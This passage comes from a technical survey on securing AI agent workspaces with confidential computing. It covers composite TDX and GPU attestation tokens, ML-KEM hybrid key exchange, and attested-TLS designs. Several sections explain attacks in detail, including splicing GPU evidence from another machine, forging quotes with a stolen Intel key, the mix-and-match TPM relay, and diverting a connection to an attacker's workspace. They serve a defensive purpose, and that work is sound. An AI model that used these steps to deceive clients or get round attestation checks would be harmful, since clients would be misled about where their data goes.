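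3. The report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
4. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* gives the name `measres` to the result of this comparison.
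6. If everything matches, the VM's user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, writes the firmware and publishes the reference values. A valid report therefore shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved, but outsiders cannot inspect most of that firmware.

### The sample token, field by field

Kostal and colleagues specify the format of the result and leave collecting the evidence to others. Their sample token has one part each for the TDX hardware, the VM's operating system and a GPU. The operating system's evidence comes from a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip that records measurements of the boot process in registers called PCRs and signs them.

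| Part | Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole token | `eat_nonce` | 16 bytes | Shows that the verifier's response is fresh |
| | `nbf`, `exp` | Eight hours apart | Start and end of validity |
| | `ear_status` | affirming | Overall verdict |
| | `ear_all_submods_bound` | true | Whether the parts provably belong together |
| `tdx` | `tdx_mrtd`, `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr3` | Five hashes | The VM's measurements |
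| | `tdx_report_data` | 64 bytes | Data that the VM's software supplied |
| | `attester_tcb_status` | OutOfDate | Patch level of the TDX platform |
| `cvm_guest` | `secureboot` | true | Whether secure boot was on |
| | `tpm_attested_pcrs` | 0 to 7 | Boot registers that the verifier checked |
| | `client_payload` | A nonce and a client identifier | Data from the client |
| | `ephemeral-transfer-keys` | One RSA key | Key for encrypting secrets to the VM |
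| `gpu_0` | `eat_nonce` | 48 bytes | Shows that the GPU's evidence is fresh |
| | `signature_verified`, `nonce_match` | true | Checks on the GPU's report |
| | `matched_env`, `unmatched_env` | Two entries each | Components with and without reference values |

The TDX part points to Intel's attestation service, the operating system part names Microsoft's policies, and the GPU part copies results from NVIDIA's verifier. Kostal and colleagues let a client release secrets only if every part is trustworthy and the verifier has established that the parts belong together. They also assume that the hardware never changes after deployment, because the token describes it only as it was when software collected the evidence. If someone adds a GPU during the token's eight-hour lifetime, the token will still look valid.

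The sample shows why a client should read more than the overall verdict. The TDX part has the status "affirming" although its platform is out of date and two Intel security advisories apply to it. The GPU part is also "affirming", although the verifier had no reference values for the chip's fuses or some of its firmware. Kostal and colleagues lean towards setting the overall status to the lowest individual status, but this does not help if the verifier has already rated each part leniently.

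The sample evidently does not come from a single real machine. Its issue date is three years before its validity period, and the GPU's model field decodes to GH100, an NVIDIA Hopper chip, while the measurements are for a newer Blackwell chip. The sample is therefore poor evidence about Azure's policies, but it shows which combinations the format allows.

The sample doesn't show how the verifier established that the parts belong together. The format has an optional field for a nonce that all the parts share, but the sample omits it. The nonces for the whole token, the client's data and the GPU all differ, and the TDX part has no nonce field. The client's nonce is a short label followed by the date and time. If a client really used such a value, an operator could predict it and collect the evidence in advance.

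PCRs 0 to 7 cover firmware and boot but not applications, so an agent workspace's client would have to identify the agent some other way, for example through RTMR3. The delivery key would also have to change, because it is RSA and has the same weakness to recorded traffic as the key in the NIST sample. The GPU's attestation key uses a 384-bit elliptic curve, so it is also vulnerable to a quantum computer.

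### Intel's composite flow

Intel Trust Authority already issues composite tokens (Intel, 2026). Client software collects a TDX quote from the VM and a separate report from each GPU through NVIDIA's driver. It sends them to Intel, which checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA. NVIDIA returns a signed token. Intel verifies this token, copies its contents into its own token and sends that to the client.

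One request can cover up to eight GPUs. The token has a pass-or-fail result for the whole group and details for each GPU, so a client can find the one that failed. In Intel's sample, both GPUs have the same nonce, but the TDX part has the placeholder "aaaaa", so the sample does not show whether the CPU and GPUs answered the same challenge. The token is valid for five minutes instead of eight hours, which leaves less time for the hardware to change. The token has no equivalent of `ear_all_submods_bound`.

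Intel's service issues no token if NVIDIA's is down, and even Intel's optional local GPU verifier needs NVIDIA's reference values. However, NVIDIA's involvement does not protect a client against a dishonest Intel, because the client receives NVIDIA's findings under Intel's signature and anyone with Intel's token-signing key could forge them. A client that wants two independent verdicts has to obtain NVIDIA's signed token and check it directly.

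### Splicing evidence from two machines

If nothing links the two devices, an operator can exploit that without forging anything. Suppose the operator has a TDX server A, whose GPU is in ordinary mode, and a server B with a GPU in confidential mode.

1. The client sends a nonce.
2. The operator obtains a quote from the confidential VM on A, with the nonce in its report data.
3. It passes the same nonce to the GPU on B, which signs a genuine report.
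4. It submits both to the verifier. The signatures, nonces and measurements are all correct.
5. The client sends the model weights to the VM on A. The VM copies them to A's GPU, where the operator reads them.

The shared nonce shows that both pieces of evidence are recent, but not that they come from the same machine. The attack works if the VM's software uses a GPU without checking it and the operator can assemble the evidence outside the VM.

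*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes that software in the VM obtain the GPU's report and include it, with some details of the server, in the report data of the CPU's TDX quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it would have to contain a hash. The operator can't swap GPU reports afterwards, because the new report would not match the quote. But the operator could still give B's report to the VM on A before the VM requests its quote, and software that did not check the report carefully would include it.

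The VM's software should therefore challenge the GPU itself instead of just forwarding the report. It should confirm that the GPU in the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted session, and send the model only through that session. If the operator then relays the session to a GPU on server B, the operator handles only encrypted data and the weights still reach a protected GPU. The client can rely on these checks because the TDX measurements identify the software that performs them.

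Intel's flow complicates this by allowing the GPU to be on a remote server. NVIDIA's driver must run on the same server as the GPU, so the VM's quote does not measure a remote GPU's driver. The remote server would need its own quote.

All of this depends on the CPU quote being genuine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted an Intel certification key from a server and used it to sign false TDX quotes. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A Jupyter notebook host and a language model front end, both built on dstack (Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX), passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no enclave. Nesting the GPU report would not have stopped the attack, because someone who can forge a quote can put any hash in it.

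| Link | Old GPU report | GPU report from another machine | Stolen Intel key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nonce in both reports | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| GPU report inside the CPU quote | Needs a nonce as well | Stops a swap after the VM makes the quote | Does not stop it |
| Measured software checks the GPU and its session | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| List of approved CPU and GPU pairs | Needs a nonce as well | Stops it | Helps if the listed servers are physically secure |

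Neither company's design includes the last row, but the tokens contain the identifiers it needs, one for the physical TDX platform and one for each GPU. A client could compare the pair with an inventory made when the servers were installed. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting a similar list for processors alone. Someone trustworthy would have to maintain the inventory and update it after every repair.

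### Whether a second root of trust helps

On Google's cloud, dstack uses a different composite, which combines a TDX quote with a quote from Google's virtual TPM and has no GPU report. According to Phala, software in the VM obtains the TDX quote, hashes it with SHA-256 and puts the hash in a field of the TPM quote that, much like report data, the caller fills. The verifier checks Intel's signature, Google's signature and the hash, and releases keys only if all three are correct.

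On its own, the hash shows only that whoever requested the TPM quote already had the TDX quote, although Phala presents it as proof that both quotes come from the same VM. Someone with a TDX server at home could rent a machine from Google and have its virtual TPM sign the hash of the home server's quote. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of this attack, which they call "mix-and-match", in which the confidential VM runs locally and its TPM requests go to a distant cloud host.

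Their defence compares the virtual TPM's PCRs with the VM's RTMRs. Both record many of the same boot stages, so a mismatch shows that the quotes come from different machines. Phala's verifier also checks the PCR values. If it accepts only those of an approved dstack image, the attack fails, because that image has the TPM sign only its own quote. A verifier that accepts any valid Google signature would miss the attack.

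Rezabek and colleagues also designed a stronger link for a customer who rents a whole server. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX quote, so the Intel evidence identifies one particular TPM. The server's physical TPM releases the matching private key only if the host started with the expected software. They proved formally that this stops relaying if nobody tampers with the hardware.

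Azure would need a link of this kind. It places an extra software layer, called a paravisor, between the hypervisor and the VM's operating system. Rezabek and colleagues say that in such designs the two sets of measurements cover different components and cannot be matched. Kostal and colleagues do not specify whether the TDX report data must contain a hash of the virtual TPM's key.

A second root adds security if the verifier requires both and the attacker controls only one. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would also need Google's virtual TPM to sign for the right software. This matters because Chuang and colleagues built their key-stealing equipment for under $1,000. A TDX quote does not show whether a server is in a guarded data centre, but Google's signature provides evidence of its location.

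The second root gives little protection against Google, which runs the virtual TPM and has physical access to the server. Rezabek and colleagues rely here on the provider's reputation, arguing that it would lose more than it could gain by physically attacking its own customers. This argument is plausible for mass surveillance but weaker for a single valuable target or a government order. If the TPM evidence is false, the client still has whatever protection TDX gives, so requiring TPM evidence as well does not make forgery easier. The main drawback is that the workspace cannot get its keys if either Intel's or Google's evidence is unavailable.

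Rezabek and colleagues warn tenants not to keep secrets in a virtual TPM that runs on the provider's host, because the provider can read its contents. Some designs run the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM's protected area instead. The Azure sample lists the TPM type only as "virtual", and the delivery key's name suggests that the key belongs to the TPM. A client should find out where that TPM runs before encrypting anything to its key.

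### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how the security firm tested TDX with an H100 on early-access Google machines. Intel's composite service did not work there at the time, so CENSUS linked the two attestations by hand. A server program in the VM created a certificate and put the certificate's hash and the client's nonce in the TDX report data. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server used the same certificate. The client then received NVIDIA's token for the GPU over this connection and uploaded its workload.

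This stops an operator outside the VM from substituting another GPU's token, because the operator lacks the certificate's private key. The server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the server program to request a fresh report. That trust is reasonable if the TDX measurements cover the program.

The most important finding for composite attestation is that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself, which runs in the VM and sets up the encrypted session. A malicious driver could undermine that session while the GPU's report still passed every check. The client therefore has to verify the driver through the CPU's measurements, for example with a hash that covers the whole system disk. A composite token with a strict GPU policy but a loose VM policy would not expose this attack.

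CENSUS could predict one of the VM's runtime measurements exactly and confirm the firmware measurement with a Google tool, but Google did not publish the firmware's source code. CENSUS also rebuilt the Intel enclave that signs TDX quotes and got a matching hash, but it found no way to do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the VM.

Intel can also recover the private key that certifies each server's attestation key, so it could sign a false quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and a client that uses TDX has to trust Intel anyway. A more practical precaution is to compare every token from Intel's service with the original quote, because CENSUS found a bug in the service during its tests. The format by Kostal and colleagues has an optional field for the raw evidence, which would make this comparison easier.

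CENSUS describes two ways to store the key to the disk that holds a workspace's files. An external broker can release it after attestation, or the VM can seal it with a virtual TPM. Sealing avoids a network dependency, but the owner cannot revoke the key later. The warning from Rezabek and colleagues also applies if the provider can read the TPM, so a broker is the safer choice for an agent on a rented server.

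Even if the VM and GPU pass attestation, an administrator may still be able to access the workspace. Schambach and colleagues point out that anyone with full rights over Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, can open a command shell inside a confidential VM. EnclaveX therefore adds the application to the composite attestation. A kernel module in the VM first has the VM and GPU attested, then hashes the running program and sends a signed result to a key service. The service gives secrets only to that program, and the VM's kernel disables memory dumps so that an administrator cannot easily copy the secrets.

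This extra layer did not measurably slow an eight-billion-parameter language model. Confidential mode itself reduced throughput by 35% to 63% compared with an ordinary VM and GPU. The loss was smallest when the server handled many requests at once.

### From one GPU to a rack

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data directly over a fast connection called NVLink. Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs never share a client's secrets this way, which rules out splitting a confidential model across them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that no longer need this assumption because they encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs in confidential mode. A token for such a system would have to show which GPUs share the connection and that each is protected.

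In a talk abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, describe the challenge of attesting the dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one trusted system. NVSwitches route traffic between GPUs, so the verifier has to check that they connect only the devices in the token. The existing formats don't fit the rack well, because Intel's service accepts eight GPUs per request and the rack's Vera processors use the Arm architecture, so they cannot produce TDX quotes.

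An all-or-nothing verdict also becomes harder to maintain. If each of 72 GPUs independently failed its check one time in a thousand, about 7% of attestations for the whole rack would fail. Operators will also replace broken parts, and under the rule that hardware stays fixed, each replacement requires attesting everything again. A format that allowed partial trust, which Kostal and colleagues leave out, could keep the healthy GPUs in use, but it would have to track which of them received the client's data.

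Each additional device also makes splicing easier to attempt, because an operator could replace that device's report with a genuine one from elsewhere. Nertney and Gilson write that one difficulty NVIDIA has met is binding separate components together to protect against relay and substitution attacks. They say the industry has to solve the open problems together.

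## Hybrid key exchange: from a browser to a Nitro enclave, and between agents

Attestation identifies the machine a client has reached, but the client's data must also stay private in transit. A workspace with its own GPU needs two key exchanges for this, one between the client and the confidential VM and one between the VM and the GPU. Prompts travel over both connections, so an operator who records both only has to break the weaker key exchange to read them.

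### How ML-KEM delivers a key

In Diffie-Hellman, the classical exchange behind most encrypted connections, each side sends a public value and combines the other side's value with a secret of its own. ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM), which needs a key pair on only one side. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, describe a KEM as three operations:

- KeyGen() → (pk, sk). The client creates a public key and a secret key.
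- Encaps(pk) → (ct, ss). The server uses the public key to create a random shared secret, ss, and a ciphertext, ct, that conceals it.
- Decaps(sk, ct) → ss. The client uses its secret key to recover the shared secret from the ciphertext.

ML-KEM uses small errors to hide the secret. A toy version illustrates this with single numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

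1. KeyGen: The client takes a public number a = 23 and picks a small secret s = 2 and a small error e = 1. It computes t = as + e = 47 and publishes a and t.
2. Encaps: The server wants to send the bit 1, which it writes as 50, about half of 101. It picks the small numbers r = 3, e<sub>1</sub> = 1 and e<sub>2</sub> = 1. It then sends u = ar + e<sub>1</sub> = 70 and v = tr + e<sub>2</sub> + 50 = 192, which leaves 91.
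3. Decaps: The client computes v − su = 91 − 140 = −49, which is 52 modulo 101. This is much closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

Without the error e, anyone could find s by dividing t by a. With numbers this small, an attacker could still find s by trying every value. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, uses 768 small secret numbers, and finding them is a lattice problem that no known algorithm solves in practice. The server sends 256 random bits this way, and both sides hash them to get a 32-byte shared secret.

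After recovering the bits, the client repeats the server's calculation and compares the resulting ciphertext with the one it received. If the two differ, Decaps returns an unrelated, random-looking secret. Without this check, an attacker could send altered ciphertexts and learn about the secret key from how the client reacts. According to Stebila and colleagues, a few thousand attempts are enough to recover the key of some lattice KEMs that lack the check.

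### X25519MLKEM768, message by message

TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol that protects web connections. Its specifications call each key-exchange method a group. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, specifies the group X25519MLKEM768, which combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519, a Diffie-Hellman exchange on an elliptic curve.

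1. The client creates one key pair for each method and sends both public keys in its first message, the ClientHello. Its share is 1,216 bytes long, with 1,184 for ML-KEM and 32 for X25519.
2. The server checks that the ML-KEM key is well formed and runs Encaps. It replies with a ServerHello whose share is 1,120 bytes long, made up of a 1,088-byte ciphertext and a 32-byte X25519 public key.
3. The client checks the length of the ciphertext and runs Decaps. Both sides also compute the X25519 secret.
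4. Both sides join the two 32-byte secrets, with the ML-KEM secret first, to make a 64-byte secret.
5. They put this secret into the TLS key derivation function, in the place where the Diffie-Hellman secret used to go. The function hashes it and derives the encryption keys from the result and a hash of the handshake messages.
6. The server sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake, already encrypted under the new keys.

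An attacker needs all 64 bytes to compute the keys. Shor's algorithm could recover the last 32 from recorded X25519 values, but the first 32 would still have 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities. A flaw in ML-KEM would reveal the first 32, but the attacker would still have to break X25519 to get the rest. The security proof assumes that the output of the key derivation function looks random as long as either half stays secret.

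A weak random number generator on the server could still defeat both halves of the exchange. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the client recovers the server's exact random input to ML-KEM. A malicious client could use that input to predict a weak generator's other outputs, including the server's X25519 secret. A confidential VM should therefore get its randomness from the processor, because the operator controls many of the other sources.

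The signature in step 6 is separate from the group and is usually still classical, so a live quantum-capable adversary could forge it.

If one side does not support a hybrid group, the two normally fall back to a classical one. Public websites need this fallback to support old browsers, but someone who controls both the client and the workspace can configure the client to offer only hybrid groups, so that the connection fails if the workspace supports none of them.

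### Hybrid or pure ML-KEM

A client can also use ML-KEM alone. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) defines a group for each of ML-KEM's three parameter sets.

| Group | Client share | Server share | Joined secret | Recommended by the IETF for general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes | 64 bytes | Yes |
| SecP256r1MLKEM768 | 1,249 bytes | 1,153 bytes | 64 bytes | No |
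| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 1,665 bytes | 1,665 bytes | 80 bytes | No |
| MLKEM512 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes | 32 bytes | No |
| MLKEM768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 32 bytes | No |
| MLKEM1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 32 bytes | No |

The IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, published the general hybrid design in July 2026 and the three hybrid groups, which are Proposed Standards, in August. Connolly's document has passed IETF review and is waiting for an editor, but it will be informational only. A "No" in the last column may only mean that few people need the group, and does not mean that the group is flawed.

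The main argument for using ML-KEM alone is simplicity. Once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, X25519 will add no security, and everyone who adopted a hybrid will have to migrate again to remove it. The US government leans this way. NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules specify ML-KEM-1024, the largest size, and do not require a second algorithm. The larger size gives a margin against gradual improvements in lattice attacks, but it would not help if someone broke the lattice-based approach altogether.

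Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, prefer hybrids for that reason. Sardar (2026) does too, in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, which collects the arguments from both sides. It cites an analysis by Nadim Kobeissi using ProVerif, a program that searches protocol designs for attacks. Kobeissi found that TLS with pure ML-KEM is secure as long as ML-KEM is, while the hybrid fails only if both parts do. A programming error that leaks the ML-KEM secret would also break the pure version but not the hybrid. ML-KEM's designers recommend combining it with an established method.

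Adding X25519 to ML-KEM takes only 32 more bytes in each direction. Some supporters of pure ML-KEM argue that it has less overhead, but Sardar found no analysis to support this.

Another argument for hybrids is that both algorithms are unlikely to fail. If each has a 5% chance of failing during the period that matters, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But the failures may not be independent. The AI results of December 2026 touched some classical cryptography as well as the mathematics behind ML-KEM, so one advance could plausibly damage both algorithms.

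A hybrid keeps a recorded conversation private longer than pure ML-KEM only if ML-KEM is broken before a quantum computer can break X25519. If someone records a conversation in 2026, breaks ML-KEM in 2029 and gets a quantum computer in 2036, the hybrid keeps it private until 2036, seven years longer than pure ML-KEM would. Since a hybrid adds only 32 bytes and might provide those extra years, it is the better choice for a workspace unless a rule forbids it. SecP384r1MLKEM1024 would suit someone who wants both a classical exchange and the largest ML-KEM.

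Software support is no longer much of an obstacle. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe X25519MLKEM768 as widely deployed, and Sardar calls hybrid exchange the de facto industry standard. *Implement JEP 527* (Chao, 2026) added all three hybrid groups to OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, in January 2026. But a browser's hybrid connection often ends at a provider's load balancer, which decrypts the traffic and forwards it. Wide support on the web therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular workspace is protected, and its owner has to make sure that the connection ends inside the enclave.

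### From a browser to a Nitro enclave

Project Eleven's *TEE Attestation from the Browser* (2025) describes a working system in which a web page verifies an AWS Nitro enclave's attestation and uses ML-KEM to establish a shared key with the enclave. The enclave runs the Proof Service for yellowpages, one of the company's products, and contains no AI agent.

1. The browser opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for many messages, over TLS. The TLS connection ends inside the enclave.
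2. The browser creates an ML-KEM-768 key pair and sends the public key. The key is new for each connection, so it also does the job of a nonce.
3. The enclave runs Encaps with this key. It hashes the ciphertext with SHA-256 and asks the Nitro Security Module, the component that signs evidence for enclaves, for an attestation document. This is Nitro's equivalent of a quote, and the hash goes into its user data field.
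4. The enclave sends the ciphertext and the document to the browser.
5. The browser checks the signature, the value of PCR8 and the hash of the ciphertext.
6. If everything is correct, the browser sends its sensitive data, encrypted with the ML-KEM secret, over the same connection.

The attestation document contains only the hash of the ciphertext, not the ML-KEM public key, so the browser has to confirm separately that the ciphertext belongs to its own key. Project Eleven suggests that hashing the public key instead might be cleaner.

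That change would weaken the system. An attacker who can impersonate the service, for example with a fraudulent TLS certificate, could forward the browser's public key to the real enclave and receive a genuine document with the hash of that key. The attacker could then discard the enclave's ciphertext, run Encaps with the same public key and send the browser the new ciphertext with the genuine document. Every check would pass, and the browser would share a secret with the attacker instead of the enclave.

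The current design prevents this because the enclave requests documents only for ciphertexts it created. If the attacker instead gave the enclave their own public key and passed the resulting ciphertext to the browser, Decaps would return a secret the attacker does not know, because the ciphertext does not match the browser's key. Hashing the public key and ciphertext together would keep this protection and simplify the browser's check.

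The inner exchange uses ML-KEM alone, but TLS adds a second layer of encryption around it. Someone who records the traffic would have to break both layers, so the combination gives much the same protection as a hybrid, even if TLS uses only an elliptic-curve key exchange.

The link to the code is weaker because Project Eleven checks only PCR8, which means it accepts any build signed with its key. A page that required an exact build might reject the enclave while a new version was being installed. The browser also downloads the code that runs this check from a website, so an attacker who controls that website can remove the check.

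The system has an enclave, attestation and a post-quantum key that the attestation document covers. It does not identify an exact build, attest a GPU or use post-quantum signatures for its evidence.

### Between agents

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) presents a post-quantum system for agents that work together. It builds on *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a classical system by an overlapping team. In both, a central registry called the Provider stores each agent's address, keys and contact policy, and the agents then talk to each other directly.

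In SAGA, an agent that wants to contact another asks the Provider for one of the other agent's one-time public keys. The two agents use it in a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the receiving agent uses the resulting shared key to encrypt an access token, which has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. SAGA's cryptography is classical throughout, so an attacker could record the exchange and the conversation and later decrypt them with a quantum computer. The token would have expired by then, but the conversation could still be valuable.

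MAGIQ uses X25519 with ML-KEM-768 for every TLS connection. Both agents also present certificates with ML-DSA-65 keys, the middle size of the post-quantum signature standard, so an attacker with a quantum computer cannot impersonate either agent in a live connection. Agents use XMSS, a signature scheme built only from hash functions, for their long-term identities.

A hash chain limits how many messages an agent may send. The agent starts with a random value s<sub>0</sub> and hashes it n times to get s<sub>n</sub>, which its owner signs. The first message includes s<sub>n−1</sub>. The receiver hashes this value once and checks that the result is s<sub>n</sub>. The next message includes s<sub>n−2</sub>, and after n messages the agent has reached its limit. Nobody else can use the remaining values, because finding the next one would mean reversing the hash.

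Avizheh and colleagues compared the two systems with one agent in Europe, one in Asia and the Provider in the western United States. Each session allowed ten requests.

| Measure | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time per task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |
| Data to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Sender's computation per request | 1.44 ms | 0.03 ms |
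| Registering a user, once | 0.002 s | 36 s |
| Registering an agent, once | 0.015 s | 36 s |

The extra time rose by only 7% from SAGA to MAGIQ, but this understates the increase in cryptography time, because most of the total in both systems is the round trip to the Provider. MAGIQ's cryptography takes about 20 milliseconds per session, which leaves about 156 for the network. If SAGA's messages took equally long to travel, its cryptography took about 9 milliseconds, less than half as much. Both amounts are small compared with the 7 to 36 seconds that the language models took per task.

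Setting up a session with post-quantum cryptography takes 42 times as much data, mostly because of certificates and signatures. One hybrid key exchange takes only about 2.3 KB. A workspace can therefore avoid most of the extra traffic by adopting hybrid exchange now and post-quantum certificates later. Hybrid exchange alone already protects conversations recorded today from being decrypted later by a quantum computer.

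The choice of signature algorithm also affects handshake speed. *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies* (Delgado, 2026) compared ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, a hash-based standard. Using SLH-DSA for the server's own certificate slowed handshakes by orders of magnitude, because the server must create a new signature for each connection. Using it only for certificates higher in the chain was much more practical.

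MAGIQ's agents do not run in enclaves. Avizheh and colleagues assume that honest parties protect their secret keys, and they rely on trusted hardware only for software on the user's side. A malicious cloud operator could therefore read an agent's keys from memory and impersonate it. XMSS is also risky on a rented server because each of its one-time keys must never be used twice. An operator who restored an old copy of the VM could erase the agent's record of recently used keys. The agent might then reuse one, and two signatures with the same key can be enough to forge a third.

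An enclave would address the first problem if the agent created its ML-DSA key inside the enclave and put a hash of the public key in the enclave's report data. The restored copy would still be a problem, since an enclave alone does not stop an operator from returning its disk to an earlier state. ML-DSA keys avoid this second problem because they have no counter to roll back.

### Between the VM and its GPU

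When a confidential VM receives a prompt over a hybrid connection, it decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again for the GPU with keys from a separate exchange. Gu and colleagues traced this exchange on NVIDIA's H100. The driver in the VM and a control processor on the GPU agree on one master secret using SPDM, a protocol with which hardware components authenticate each other and set up encrypted sessions. The driver and processor derive all their other keys from that secret.

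Gu and colleagues count 44 derived keys. Thirty-two protect bulk data. Each of the eight copy engines has four of these, with separate keys for each direction and for the operating system and ordinary programs. The other twelve protect commands, memory cleaning and error reports. Each channel has its own counters, so a host cannot replay old data. But someone who finds the master secret can derive all 44 keys.

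The operator can easily record the encrypted traffic between the VM and the GPU. The VM puts encrypted data in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, where the GPU collects it. The host can copy everything in this buffer without attaching a probe to the server. NVIDIA also lists a newer path that encrypts data directly on the connection instead of using a staging buffer. The operator could still record the traffic on that path, but would need a probe.

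The H100's key exchange is almost certainly classical. According to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, SPDM had no post-quantum key exchange until version 1.4, published in May 2025. The H100 and the first Blackwell GPUs were on sale by then. NVIDIA (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 and a 384-bit elliptic curve for its network cards, which is a further hint that the H100's exchange is classical.

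If so, an operator could record the handshake and the staging buffer now and use Shor's algorithm later to compute the master secret. This would reveal the model weights, the prompts and the model's replies, even if the client's own connection resisted the same attack. Storing this data is feasible, because a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB and the VM usually copies it to the GPU only once. API keys are safer if a credential proxy adds them after the model has replied, because they then never reach the GPU.

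One master secret can protect data for a long time. NVIDIA says a GPU must reset and erase its memory before starting a new SPDM session, and recommends keeping the driver loaded to avoid this between jobs. A server that runs for a month without a reset would therefore expose a month of prompts to someone who broke one exchange. According to NVIDIA, a 2025 driver release did not support key rotation for Blackwell in single-GPU mode. Rotation would not help against this attack if the new keys came from the same master secret.

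SPDM 1.4 supports all three sizes of ML-KEM, along with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. DMTF, the industry body that publishes SPDM, was still asking its members whether they wanted hybrid schemes (DMTF, 2024). A manufacturer cannot safely copy the TLS method of joining two secrets, because the security analysis of that method depends on how TLS includes the handshake messages in its keys. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn against assuming that the same method works in other protocols.

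NVIDIA could perhaps add ML-KEM to existing GPUs through a driver update, since Gu and colleagues found that the control processor's firmware usually comes with the driver. The operator's old recordings would remain vulnerable, and the GPU would still sign its attestation reports with classical keys.

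## The diversion attack on attested TLS, and its repairs

A hybrid key exchange keeps traffic between two endpoints private, but it does not prove to the client that the other endpoint is the attested workspace. Attested TLS is meant to provide that proof by combining a TLS connection with remote attestation of one or both endpoints. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that several of the best-known designs let an attacker substitute a different machine for the workspace.

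### Before, during and after the handshake

In an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake, the server sends its key share, then a certificate and a signature. In the certificate, a certificate authority vouches for the server's name and long-term public key, and the server makes the signature with the matching private key. Each side ends with a Finished message, which is a check on all the earlier messages. Attestation can come before, during or after this sequence.

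Intel's RA-TLS attests before the handshake. The enclave creates a key pair, gets a quote whose report data contains a hash of the public key, and puts the quote in a self-signed certificate. It can use one quote for many connections, which is fast, but the client supplies no nonce, so the quote may be old. The quote links a measurement to a key but not to any particular connection.

An IETF draft known as TLS-a specifies attestation during the handshake. The client sends a nonce in its ClientHello, and before sending its certificate, the enclave gets a new quote that covers the nonce. The quote is fresh, but it can't cover the key that will encrypt the client's data, because TLS derives that key from all the messages up to the server's Finished, which the enclave sends after the quote.

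Attesting after the handshake avoids this problem. The two sides set up an ordinary connection, and the client asks for a quote before it sends any data. By then both sides can calculate an exporter value, which TLS derives from the connection's secrets for other protocols to use. A quote that covers this value is tied to that connection only. Attesting this way adds at least one network round trip.

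### Which software, but not whose machine

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that RA-TLS and TLS-a both replace TLS's check of the server's identity with attestation, when they should add attestation to that check. The server sends its quote in place of its usual certificate and signs the handshake with a key that the enclave created. The client learns which software it has connected to, but not whose machine that software runs on.

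In a February 2025 message to the IETF's TLS group, Sardar used a bank as an example. A customer who connects to the bank's website would get proof that some server runs the expected software in a genuine enclave, but no proof that the server is the bank's. An attacker who controls the network could therefore send the customer to any other server running the same software. This diversion attack works even if the hardware and attestation are perfect.

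Diversion to another server running the same program is more serious for agent workspaces than for the bank, because a provider may run the same image for many customers. A malicious operator could open an account, start its own workspace and send a client's connection there. The quote would be genuine and every measurement would match, so the client would upload files and API keys to a workspace the operator can log in to.

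An attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't need a matching workspace and can divert the client to a machine with no enclave. The key can come from any machine in the world that the client's policy accepts, as long as the manufacturer hasn't revoked it. Sardar points out that a cloud operator who attacked its own machine would have no reason to report the attack.

Sardar recommends requiring both an ordinary certificate and a quote. The certificate prevents diversion to somebody else's workspace, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key would also need the right certificate key. How much this helps depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get a certificate. Certificate authorities often issue one to anybody who can answer a challenge at the domain's address, and an operator who controls the workspace's network may be able to do that. A client can prevent this attack by accepting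 only the certificate key it learned in advance from the workspace's owner.

### What the formal model tested

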